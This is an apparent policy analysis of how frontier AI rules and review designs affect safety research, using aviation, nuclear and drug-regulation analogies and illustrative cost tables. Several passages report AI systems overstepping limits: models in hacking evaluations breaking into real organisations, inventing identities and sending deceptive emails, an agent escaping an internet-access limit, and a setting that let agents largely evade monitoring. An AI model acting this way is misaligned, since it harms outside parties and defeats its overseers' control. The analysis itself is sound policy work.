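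The follow-up reporting requirements are heavier than in California. A company must send progress reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include a root cause analysis, so some of the staff time goes into work a safety team would want to do anyway. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company has much more to lose than under SB 53.

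### The federal government's thirty days

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who might get it well before the public does.

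The administration agreed on the framework with a group of leading companies in August and decided not to publish it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained so on 13 October, when Conner wrote. The threshold for coverage is classified, and developers learn it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Nolan and other reporters that it does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

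The direct cost to safety research is modest. If the $2 million study had to wait for the model's release, a month's delay would reduce its $400,000 expected return by $48,000 to $120,000 at the invented rates used earlier. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and a company that does so can use the time for its own testing.

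Uncertainty about the standard for approval may discourage research more than the wait does. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company invests less in research when the evaluator doesn't commit to a standard beforehand, and the White House framework's standard is secret. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. They would then miss whatever the government's testers might have found.

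The framework also affects who gets to study a model early. Under the order, developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners, and De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations have access, with no published selection criteria. She expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Outside safety researchers could have to wait for the public release while banks and software companies use the model.

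### Whether staff lose access during the review

One press report would make the framework much more important for safety research if it is true. On 4 August Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, and that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan repeated the claim two days later, writing that the report "seems to suggest" that a company's own staff would have limited use of their model while the government examined it.

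The claim about developers' own researchers is unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is thin. Axios relied on unnamed people who knew about the White House meetings, Nolan cited Axios, and nobody outside those meetings can check the framework. The executive order doesn't limit a company's staff, but it does set confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider risk" requirements for the government's access. This suggests that the employees in question could be government employees handling a company's secrets. Axios' wording could refer to either group.

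If Nolan's reading is correct, the timing would be bad for safety research. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, but a finished model may exist for only a few weeks before launch, and that is when safety teams can test the version people will use. Staff could still study a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. But late training often changes how a model responds, so a trick that gets past a checkpoint's safeguards may fail on the finished model, and the finished model may have weaknesses that the checkpoint lacks. Interpretability results from a checkpoint may not apply to the finished model either, because they describe one particular set of weights.

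The limit could also conflict with the European Code, which recommends giving outside evaluators twenty business days. That is four weeks, almost the same length as the American window. If the evaluators could use the model during the government's review, a company could complete both periods in a month. Otherwise the periods would run one after the other and take about two months, which would give the company a reason to allow the evaluators less time than the Code recommends.

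Nolan points out that earlier proposals for governing AI often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models, and that such a model played a part in the Hugging Face attack. A narrower limit might be sensible, keeping most engineers off a new model for a month while the safety team continues to use it, with logs. This would reduce the danger with little loss of research. No published account mentions or rules out an exception for safety teams.

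### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June the Commerce Department used a much stronger power than the voluntary framework. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), written by lawyers, reports that within days of the public release of Claude Fable 5, the department ordered Anthropic under export-control law to stop any foreign national from using the model. The department cited reports that users could override the model's safeguards and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access. The order also led to the takedown of the Mythos model, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, which described the controls as effectively a licensing regime. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

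Nothing in these accounts suggests that the department wanted to restrict research, but outside researchers studying the models lost access without warning, along with every other customer. The order may also have affected Anthropic's own researchers, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers and American export rules generally treat giving a foreign national controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The published accounts don't report whether the order affected them or whether any safety project stopped.

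The reason for the order could have a longer effect than the nineteen days the company went without its product. A weakness in the safeguards became known, and a developer watching this might decide to say less about how people get past its own safeguards. But keeping quiet wouldn't help if outsiders found the weakness, and a company that found it first could repair it before launch. The episode therefore gives developers more reason to test before release and less reason to publish afterwards. Its effect on research would depend on whether companies expect to find flaws they can fix, as in the earlier example of the repair costing 10 or 35.

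Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while officials built the new framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. OpenAI complied but told the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". De Mooy says access was limited for two weeks. Neither event followed a published standard, and she notes that nobody has defined when the government's review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

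### Pauses that companies chose

Companies themselves caused the largest documented interruptions to safety testing in 2026. On 23 July Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability, which it later resumed. A week after the halt, it disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during evaluations with faulty settings. Meta then became the third large developer to disclose a breach during safety testing, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan reports that the testing contractor Irregular set up the evaluation wrongly, and that Meta's model got onto the internet and broke into another company's service.

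The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had similar trouble. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July hacking evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It is now building new network controls and live monitoring, so these tests will cost more, as anthrax research did after laboratories had to pay for guards and cameras.

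OpenAI said publicly in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a limit on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Because that pause covered evaluation, it must have interrupted some safety work along with product development.

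No statute required these pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped because their tests or training had become dangerous, and a month without hacking evaluations may well have been safer than another month of faulty ones. Fear of regulators and lawsuits could have played a part, but the companies' statements don't establish that. The number of outside evaluations dropped in the summer of 2026, just after the executive order, so someone who looked only at that number could easily blame the order.

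### What compliance costs

The figure that comes up most in the American debate is a November 2025 estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers every kind of state AI law and includes no figure for what a frontier developer would spend to comply.

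In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. The Center for Data Innovation argued the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, but researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that the centre had misused their numbers. Neither estimate covers the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

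No frontier developer appears to have published what complying with SB 53 or the European Code costs. If, as a rough guess, all the current rules together occupy 20 people at $1 million each a year, the total of $20 million is 4% of revenue for a company that has just crossed California's $500 million threshold, but negligible for one that spends billions on computing. Those 20 people could be a large part of the team that knows how to test whether a model can help with pathogens or hacking. The number of specialists that compliance takes from research is therefore more useful to know than the cost in dollars.

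Developers' spending on safety research is just as hard to determine. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to that. No law on frontier models was in force, so mandatory review can't have caused the reported shortfall. Because spending can fall so far short of a stated commitment, any company's ratio of compliance cost to safety research would be guesswork.

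Small developers are the most likely to find the burden heavy, but the current thresholds exclude most of them. California's SB 53, for example, places no requirements on a start-up that trains models with fewer than 10^26 operations. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state, as Keith reports. Schruers represents technology companies and was speaking about state AI laws in general, including rules on age verification.

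### Whether safety work has grown or shrunk

Some safety work has grown alongside the new rules. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased systems. The five largest American developers had all agreed to give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Under the accord the companies signed with the White House, they are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

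None of those American arrangements is compulsory, so they can't show what mandatory review does. The threat of it may have helped bring about the May agreements. Tom's Hardware notes that they came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review before release. But agreements of this kind take longer than a day to negotiate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the center since 2024.

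Published frameworks are also weak evidence of the law's effect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, but Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before California passed the law. The law makes these promises enforceable and stops companies from quietly withdrawing their frameworks, but it is unknown whether this has led to any additional experiments.

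The European Code is the most plausible case of a rule producing research that companies wouldn't otherwise have done, because it requires outside evaluators, time and access. A good test would compare how long evaluators had with models before and after enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, or compare the companies that signed the Code with Meta, which did not sign. Nobody has published either comparison.

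De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. An unpublished government test that finds a flaw still helps the developer who hears about it, but it does little for researchers at other companies, who might have found the same flaw in their own models.

The evidence of deterrence consists mostly of predictions that companies might avoid a framework they can't read, staff might lose access to a model under review, and developers might publish less about broken safeguards after what happened to Anthropic. No public record identifies a safety study that a developer abandoned because of SB 53, the EU Act or the executive order. This offers limited reassurance, since a company has no reason to announce such a decision and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

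No one has measured whether current rules have increased or reduced safety research overall. That would require a count of safety studies, or of the staff and computing power used for them, from before and after each rule took effect, and no developer has published one. The closest available figure is the 40 assessments, but those are the government's tests, not the companies' own.

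## Choosing what is reviewed, how fast, and what the developer gains

Legislators are drafting further rules on frontier AI without waiting to learn how the current ones have affected safety research. They have to decide what a review covers, how long it may take, what a developer gains from a good study, and who conducts and pays for the review. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, medicines and banks have tried most of the options.

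### Safety equipment for small aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new instrument for a certified American aircraft normally needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the device and then, separately, its installation. These approvals keep bad parts out of aircraft, but they also delayed devices that could make flying safer, such as an indicator that warns a pilot when the wing is close to stalling. In 2014 the agency simplified approval of those indicators. Two years later it did the same for other safety equipment that no regulation requires, such as fire extinguishers and terrain warning systems.

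Under the FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), the maker chooses an industry standard and signs a statement that the device meets it, and the agency typically doesn't audit the factory. The device must aim to improve safety measurably. The maker must assume that the device will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would have no more than a minor effect on the flight. Pilots may not use the device in place of a required instrument, so buying a cheap gauge doesn't remove the need for a certified one.

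According to a 2019 article in the FAA's safety magazine, the agency had approved about a dozen products after three years. Rosen Sunvisor Systems, which makes cockpit visors, got its first approval in a month and a half, compared with 18 to 24 months by the usual route. AeroVonics, which makes a two-inch flight display, estimated that reaching the market cost it about 90% less, but couldn't say the process was quicker. Both companies had succeeded and were talking to their regulator's magazine, and the article has no accident figures.

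Some applicants stretched the idea of safety equipment. The approved products include USB chargers, which can keep a pilot's tablet of charts running but that many pilots would buy anyway. This does little harm, because a device qualifies only if its failure would be minor. Because of that requirement, the agency sent complex autopilots, which move the main flight controls, back to the ordinary approval process.

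### Nuclear plants and their old controls

Many American reactors still use their original analogue safety controls, including the systems that shut the reactor down in an emergency. Digital replacements can be more reliable and leave less room for human error during testing. *Agency-wide Digital Instrumentation and Controls Action Plan to Improve Regulatory Processes* (2016), a draft by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, reports that plants wanted these benefits but that some hesitated to apply for approval while the outcome was so uncertain. The draft also cites 2013 data in which emergency shutdowns caused by failing safety equipment were becoming more common.

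The commission had good reason to be cautious. A reactor has several independent safety channels so that one can fail harmlessly, but if they all run the same software, one bug could disable them all.

Duke Energy converted its Oconee plant in South Carolina to digital safety controls between 2011 and 2013. The review took five years, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, in Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control Pilot Upgrade*, Hunton, England and colleagues (2020) blamed the delays and overspending at Oconee for a "chilling effect" on upgrades at other plants.

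Over the same two decades, plants largely finished converting equipment that isn't safety-related, such as turbine controls, according to NEI. Regulation 50.59 lets a plant make many changes without prior NRC approval if its own analysis shows that they qualify. The strictest review therefore applied to the most important equipment, which stayed the oldest. The NRC's *Integrated Action Plan to Modernize Digital Instrumentation and Controls Regulatory Infrastructure* (2017) notes that several plants had done the 50.59 analysis improperly, and that others hesitated to use the rule because they were unsure how the commission would apply it.

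The commission then changed its process so that it could approve an upgrade before the plant had finished testing the new system (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). Hunton and colleagues found that companies still held back because nobody wanted to be first. The Department of Energy, which funds the laboratory, supported a pilot at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to share that risk and record the lessons. The NRC accepted Limerick's application for review in December 2022 and approved it in January 2026. Limerick is the first operating plant with permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, according to the NRC (2026). Constellation (2026), the owner, puts the cost at $167 million.

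A reactor's shutdown system deserves more scrutiny than a sun visor. The problem at the nuclear plants was that the old controls could stay in service without a new approval while their replacements waited for one. Requiring approval for every change to a released AI model would cause the same problem, because a known weakness would remain open to attackers while the reviewer examined the fix.

### Exempting safety studies without exempting everything

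The label "safety" is a poor basis for exempting AI research from review. A team that trains a model to hack more skilfully can truthfully describe the work as research into dangerous capabilities, then use the same training method in its next product. Research done for safety can also cause harm, as when agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

The aviation policy suggests a better test, based on what would happen if the study went wrong. An exempt study might have to run on machines without internet access, use a model below a stated level of ability, and keep that model away from customers. Just as the aviation policy bans replacing required instruments, the exemption would ban putting the study's model, or a copy trained from it, into a product. Riskier studies would go to a higher tier, as the World Bank's dams did.

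Ideas are much harder to stop from moving, because engineers remember what worked. Warning signs would be exempt projects that use a growing share of a company's computing power but produce few safety findings, or exempt methods that appear in products a few months later. A reviewer could pick a handful of exempt projects each year and trace what became of their models. Similarly, the FAA's policy recommended a database of units sold and users' reports to find out whether the equipment worked.

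### Deadlines for drug reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return the agency agreed to try to decide most ordinary applications within twelve months, later cut to ten, and urgent ones within six. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the extra staff had shortened reviews, regardless of who paid for the staff. Deadlines without the extra staff might have achieved much less.

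Critics feared that hurried reviewers would approve dangerous drugs. GAO found that 3.5% of the drugs approved between 1993 and 2000 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the previous eight years, a difference of only a drug or two. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data and the researchers corrected some of it, but in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. This may be partly because doubtful drugs take longer to review.

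Even so, faster review probably did more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

Evaluators of AI models often have far less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders' access before a release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability, while long access takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release date. If a reviewer publishes the date of every decision,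 outsiders can check whether decisions bunch just before the deadline and whether the models involved cause more trouble later.

### When the deadline passes

A company can't sell a new drug without FDA approval, even if the agency misses its review deadline. But it may begin testing an unapproved drug on people thirty days after sending the agency its plan, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". This system of notification with a waiting period may be the closest existing model for reviewing an AI safety study. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA found that the agency had put about 9% of one year's applications on hold.

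Approval by default can go wrong if the reviewer is understaffed. An official who can't finish in thirty days and would be blamed for an accident has good reason to object on day 29 and sort out the details later. A rising share of late, vaguely explained objections would be a sign of this. The FDA has to explain a hold in writing and answer the company's full response within another thirty days, so a hold can't quietly become a refusal.

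Reviewers also need advance notice of what they will have to review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Regulatory Issue Summary for Digital I&C* asked plants to voluntarily report planned upgrades, because the commission budgets two years ahead. An AI agency that learned of a large study only when the thirty days began would face the same problem, with much less time to hire anyone.

### Early meetings and approval of whole programmes

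The FAA advises makers of safety equipment to discuss a design with the agency before they apply. About half of its applicants had never dealt with the agency, and the engineer who ran the programme part-time spent much of his time helping them write their documents. These meetings take up the reviewer's staff time, but they save applicants from preparing the wrong evidence.

The FDA goes further and can agree in writing that a planned trial will support approval if it succeeds. This resembles the commitment to a standard that encourages research in Henry and Ottaviani's model. But the agency can withdraw its agreement if the science changes. Amarin's trial had already shown that its fish-oil drug lowered blood fats when the agency withdrew their agreement in 2013, because other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering blood fats prevented heart attacks. A later trial found that the drug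 did prevent heart attacks, and the agency approved the wider use in 2019. A reviewer's promise to AI researchers should probably have an expiry date, because their views of what makes a good test change faster than doctors' views of blood fats.

A reviewer can also approve a whole programme of studies at once. In Britain, a project licence for research on animals covers a programme of work for up to five years, and officials should normally decide on an application within 40 working days. The team can run many experiments under the licence, provided it keeps to the species, procedures and levels of suffering the licence allows. The delay mainly affects the first experiment, and the effort of applying is spread over all of them.

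Programme approval fails if the description is so broad that it covers anything, or if the work slowly moves outside it. A licence that needs no amendment in five years may be too vague, because research rarely goes to plan. For AI research, the description could specify the largest model the team may train, what abilities the team may give that model, who may use it and when the team must delete it.

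The FAA and the nuclear commission both let applicants reuse earlier approvals that cover equipment. Once the FAA accepts a standard for one device, makers of similar devices can rely on it. The Limerick nuclear plant could use the quicker review only if it chose a digital platform that the commission had already approved in general. A reviewer of AI research could likewise approve a secure testing environment once and let several teams use it.

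### What long trials did to cancer research

The payoff from research depends on the evidence a review requires as well as the review's speed, as Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams showed in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A US patent normally lasts twenty years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin trials, so each extra year of testing removes a year of protected sales. A company may need only a year or two to prove that a drug helps people with advanced cancer live longer. For an early cancer it may need ten years, because most patients survive for years anyway.

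Companies do invest less in early cancers. Private research was about 9% lower for groups of patients whose five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher. The pattern was much weaker in publicly funded trials, and it did not appear for leukaemia and other blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood. This makes it less likely that companies invest less in early cancers simply because they are harder to treat. Budish and his colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, though that figure depends on assumptions about how much longer patients would have lived if companies had spent more.

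Accepting earlier evidence would have helped much more than a faster reviewer, because the trials took most of the time. A reviewer of AI models who gave credit only for safeguards that had worked for a year in public use would push companies away from slow work such as interpretability, since they might replace the model before the year was up. But earlier evidence may not predict the outcomes people care about. A company could steadily improve its score on a test of refusals while real misuse stayed the same, so the reviewer would need to compare the scores with incident reports.

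### Paying for studies of children

For many years companies rarely tested drugs on children, and doctors had to guess the dose. Under a 1997 law, a company that studies a drug in children as the FDA requested gets six more months without competition from generic versions, on sales to adults as well as children.

Because the company gets the six months whether or not the drug works in children, it isn't rewarded for hiding a bad result or repeating the trial until it succeeds by chance, as it might be if the extension depended on passing. The offer was also effective. GAO reported in 2007 that companies had agreed to 81% of the FDA's requests for drugs still under patent, and that 87% of the drugs that earned the extension got important changes to their labels.

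But this was an expensive way to buy research. Jennifer Li and colleagues studied nine of these drugs in 2007. The trials cost about $12 million for a typical drug, and the company's typical net gain was $134 million, ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a profit of more than $500 million. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found a median gain of $176 million for drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Patients and insurers paid for this by buying the expensive brand for another six months. The reward depends on how well a drug sells to adults, so companies had most to gain from studying best-sellers. They had little reason to study old drugs whose patents had expired, so the National Institutes of Health had to fund those trials.

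A reward for AI safety studies should therefore depend on the study's cost or its value to others, not on the model's sales. Paying developers for any usable result, favorable or not, would meet this condition. An extra six months of exclusive sales would tie the reward to sales, and would make little sense for models that companies replace within months.

Another reward is a faster review of a different product. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases has received a voucher that it can use for a fast review of any other drug or sell. Some vouchers have sold for more than $100 million. Congress later extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases, but Thomas Hwang and colleagues found in 2019 that this extension hadn't increased the number of new drugs entering trials for those diseases. A similar credit for AI developers would have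 the further drawback of shortening the review of a new model to reward research on an old one.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works in a developer's offices with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two trials so far, both voluntary. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. This revealed that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they couldn't query the model involved.

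An embedded assessor could make review less of a deterrent to research. A team wouldn't need to write a long application for each study, because the assessor would already know the systems and could ask questions in person. Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors can also test a model while training continues, without delaying its release. Finding a flaw early may also save the developer money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

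The company has to vet, supervise and equip the assessors, and it exposes itself to lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a theft of its data. Charnock and colleagues warn that if embedding stays voluntary, companies that accept assessors will take on these legal and reputational risks while those that refuse avoid them, which could have a chilling effect on the assessments. Requiring embedding would remove the advantage of refusing but not the legal risk, which needs a conditional safe harbour like the one for pilots.

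One of their suggestions is to reassure developers with a contract that lets them withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. This could defeat the purpose of the assessment, because a company would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad. If a rule allowed withdrawal at all, it should let the assessor announce the withdrawal.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Assessors who stay that long may come to see things as the company does. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the company check the findings, and that assessors wait before joining a competitor, as senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Reports that grow steadily milder, or assessors who take jobs with the company they assessed,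 would suggest that the safeguards weren't working.

Few organisations can do this work. The people at METR and Redwood Research are safety researchers themselves, so a law requiring permanent assessors at every large developer could take them away from their own studies. Until more people had trained as assessors, the law might reduce the research it was meant to protect.

### Sharing one assessment

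Several governments may want to check the same model. Aviation authorities already share some of the work of checking aircraft. According to GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024), American aircraft and engines need approval from the FAA and from each country that imports them, but agreements covering the five largest export markets let authorities accept or validate one another's decisions. GAO recommended that the FAA evaluate how well the process works.

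When authorities share reviews, they risk all inheriting one authority's mistake. Other countries relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European officials insisted on examining the plane themselves before it could fly in Europe again. When a second authority starts redoing the first one's work, it is a sign that trust has broken down, and it brings back the duplicated cost that sharing was supposed to remove.

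For AI, a single assessment could serve as evidence for the European Code's outside evaluation, Illinois's yearly audit and California's reports on internal use. Each authority could then run a few randomly chosen tests of its own to check whether the assessor had missed anything. This would probably cost a developer less than three full assessments, just as using one ethics board costs a hospital study less than using dozens.

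### Who pays for the review

Drug companies now pay most of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, and an application that relies on clinical trials costs more than $4 million in fees. That is affordable for a product with years of sales ahead, but a similar fee would prevent most safety studies, which earn little. In the fee law's first decade, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so it added staff for reviews before sale but not for later safety checks.

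The nuclear commission bills plants by the hour for reviewing their applications, so a slow review means higher fees as well as a longer wait. By contrast, the Department of Energy helped fund Limerick, the first applicant, which faced the greatest uncertainty. Later applicants can learn from its experience, though it is too early to say how many will follow. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that some reforms of nuclear licensing can slow the process for years while the agency and the companies learn the new rules.

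Safety research is scarce because most of its benefit goes to people other than the developer, and public funding would suit reviews of it for the same reason. A government could pay for the reviews with a general levy on large developers, so that the cost did not fall on individual studies. However, legislators can cut the budget, and the first sign would be a longer queue for review.

### The financial sandbox

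In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test new financial products on a limited number of real customers before they have a full licence. Each company has an assigned official to help it. The authority accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants. In 2017 it reported that about 90% of the companies in the first group that had finished testing were preparing a wider launch.

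Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (2020) compared companies that entered the sandbox with others that hadn't. After entry, companies raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital increased by half. Investors may have worried less about the regulator's eventual decision or treated admission as a mark of quality. But the authority picked the companies it thought most promising, which could explain part of the difference. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska argue that a sandbox can amount to "riskwashing", in which official approval makes a risky product look safe.

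The study measured money raised, so it doesn't show that the products were safer. For AI, the most useful feature would be permission to compare two safeguards on real users under supervision. The Michigan hospitals could have used something similar for their checklist.

### Three designs for one study

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to hide a goal from its users, to find out whether the company's usual tests would detect the goal. The study has the same cost, odds and value as the earlier $2 million study, so the return formula gives $400,000 without review. The numbers for the three designs below are also invented. In all three, the reviewer lets nine studies in ten go ahead.

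- **Prior approval.** The review takes six months and the application costs $150,000.
- **Notification.** The developer sends a shorter notice, which costs $50,000, and may begin after thirty days unless the reviewer objects.
- **Programme approval with a reward.** One application, costing $300,000 and taking six months, covers ten studies, or $30,000 each. Only the first study has to wait. The reviewer pays 5% of a study's cost for any usable result, good or bad, which comes to $100,000 here.

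The table gives the expected return in thousands of dollars. It also includes a study a tenth of the size, with the reward cut in proportion and the other costs unchanged.

| Design | $2 million study, result loses 2% a month | $2 million study, result loses 5% a month | $200,000 study, result loses 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| Prior approval | −49 | −438 | −140 |
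| Notification | 267 | 202 | −18 |
| Programme, first study | 143 | −246 | −13 |
| Programme, later studies | 402 | 402 | 13 |

With these numbers, a slow reviewer deters the developer much more than a strict one does. Prior approval stops the study in every column, and at 2% a month the larger study would lose $38,000 even if approval were certain. Under notification, the same study would still be worth proposing if the reviewer objected to eight notices in ten.

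Later studies in an approved programme are worth as much to the developer as they would be with no review, and the reviewer expects to pay about $72,000 for each. The programme is also the only design under which the small study is worth its cost to the developer. However, the developer must plan enough studies to justify the application. At 2% a month, the programme is better than notification for a developer planning four or more large studies, but not for one planning three.

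The table leaves out the harm a dangerous study could do to other people. Suppose a usable result is worth $5 million to the public, and one proposal in a hundred would lead to a serious accident, such as a stolen model, if it went ahead. A reviewer with thirty days misses 40% of these dangerous proposals. Each notice therefore brings the public an expected benefit of $3.6 million and a 0.4% chance of an accident. Nobody proposes the study under prior approval, so notification is better if an accident would cost less than about $900 million.

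A study of a small deceptive model on isolated machines would probably fall well below that figure. A study that gave a leading model new skill with pathogens could exceed it, and in that case the rule-maker might keep prior approval and pay the developer for the delay. In the earlier example, a reward of about $70,000 made up for a six-month wait. If the result loses 5% of its value a month, the reward would have to be about $610,000, so the reviewer would save money by hiring enough staff to decide sooner.

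## Detecting a deterrent effect once review is in force

Those three designs rest on invented numbers, so a legislator who picks one won't know beforehand how real developers will respond. It is hard to find out afterwards because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 applications in its first year and approves 38 of them within a month. Its files would look the same whether or not researchers had read the form and given up on another 30 studies, so they can't show that the burden is light.

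An evaluator has to estimate how much research there would have been without the rule, which requires data from before the rule began. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) reports that neither the European Commission nor the European Medicines Agency had comparable data on drug trials from before May 2004, when the directive was due to take effect. The Commission did not launch a full study until 2008.

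### What to record before the rule starts

The baseline should cover five things for each developer:

- **Safety studies begun.** The definition matters more than the number. It could be any project with a written plan and at least two weeks of one person's time, and it has to stay the same after the rule starts.
- **Staff.** Full-time equivalents are better than job titles, because a company can rename a team overnight.
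- **Spending.** This should exclude the cost of complying with the rule, or more paperwork will look like more research.
- **Computing time.** Usage logs are hard to falsify and can be checked against the other figures.
- **Outside access granted.** This means how many evaluators had access, for how many days, and whether they could use a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

Published research is a poor measure of how much safety research companies do. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 383 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025, using an AI model to sort papers by title and abstract. The main database contained nothing by Anthropic, so they took its papers from the company's website, and their count seems to leave out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. *How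 Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns against comparing Google DeepMind's list of papers with the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. Outside estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which gives a sense of scale but is too imprecise to detect a 15% change.

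The companies will have to supply the figures themselves, in confidence, and an auditor should check a sample against project records. A developer that dislikes the rule has a reason to exaggerate its baseline so that later figures look like a decline.

One year of figures isn't enough to detect a deterrent effect, because people react to a rule before it starts. Drug trials in Germany needed only a notification until August 2004, when authorisation became mandatory. Hartmann found a steep rise in notifications that spring and early summer, as sponsors hurried to avoid the new system. Anyone who used those months as the baseline would have overstated the fall that followed. He averaged three years on each side, which reduces the effect of the rush on the baseline but doesn't remove it.

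California's law is already in force, so a baseline from before it took effect must now come from old records. Researchers have only weeks left to collect one in New York, but in Illinois they have until audits begin in 2028.

### What to track afterwards

Time to decision is the easiest measure. The evaluator should publish the median time and the times for the slowest tenth of decisions, separately for small and large studies, and count from when a team first contacts the reviewer. If the count starts at the formal application, a reviewer can shorten the official wait by prolonging the discussions beforehand.

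When a team withdraws an application, it should record the reason at the time, because different causes need different remedies. For example, a team might withdraw because the company replaced the model before the review finished, which is a problem of delay, or because it was asked for a third set of documents, which is a problem of the burden of compliance.

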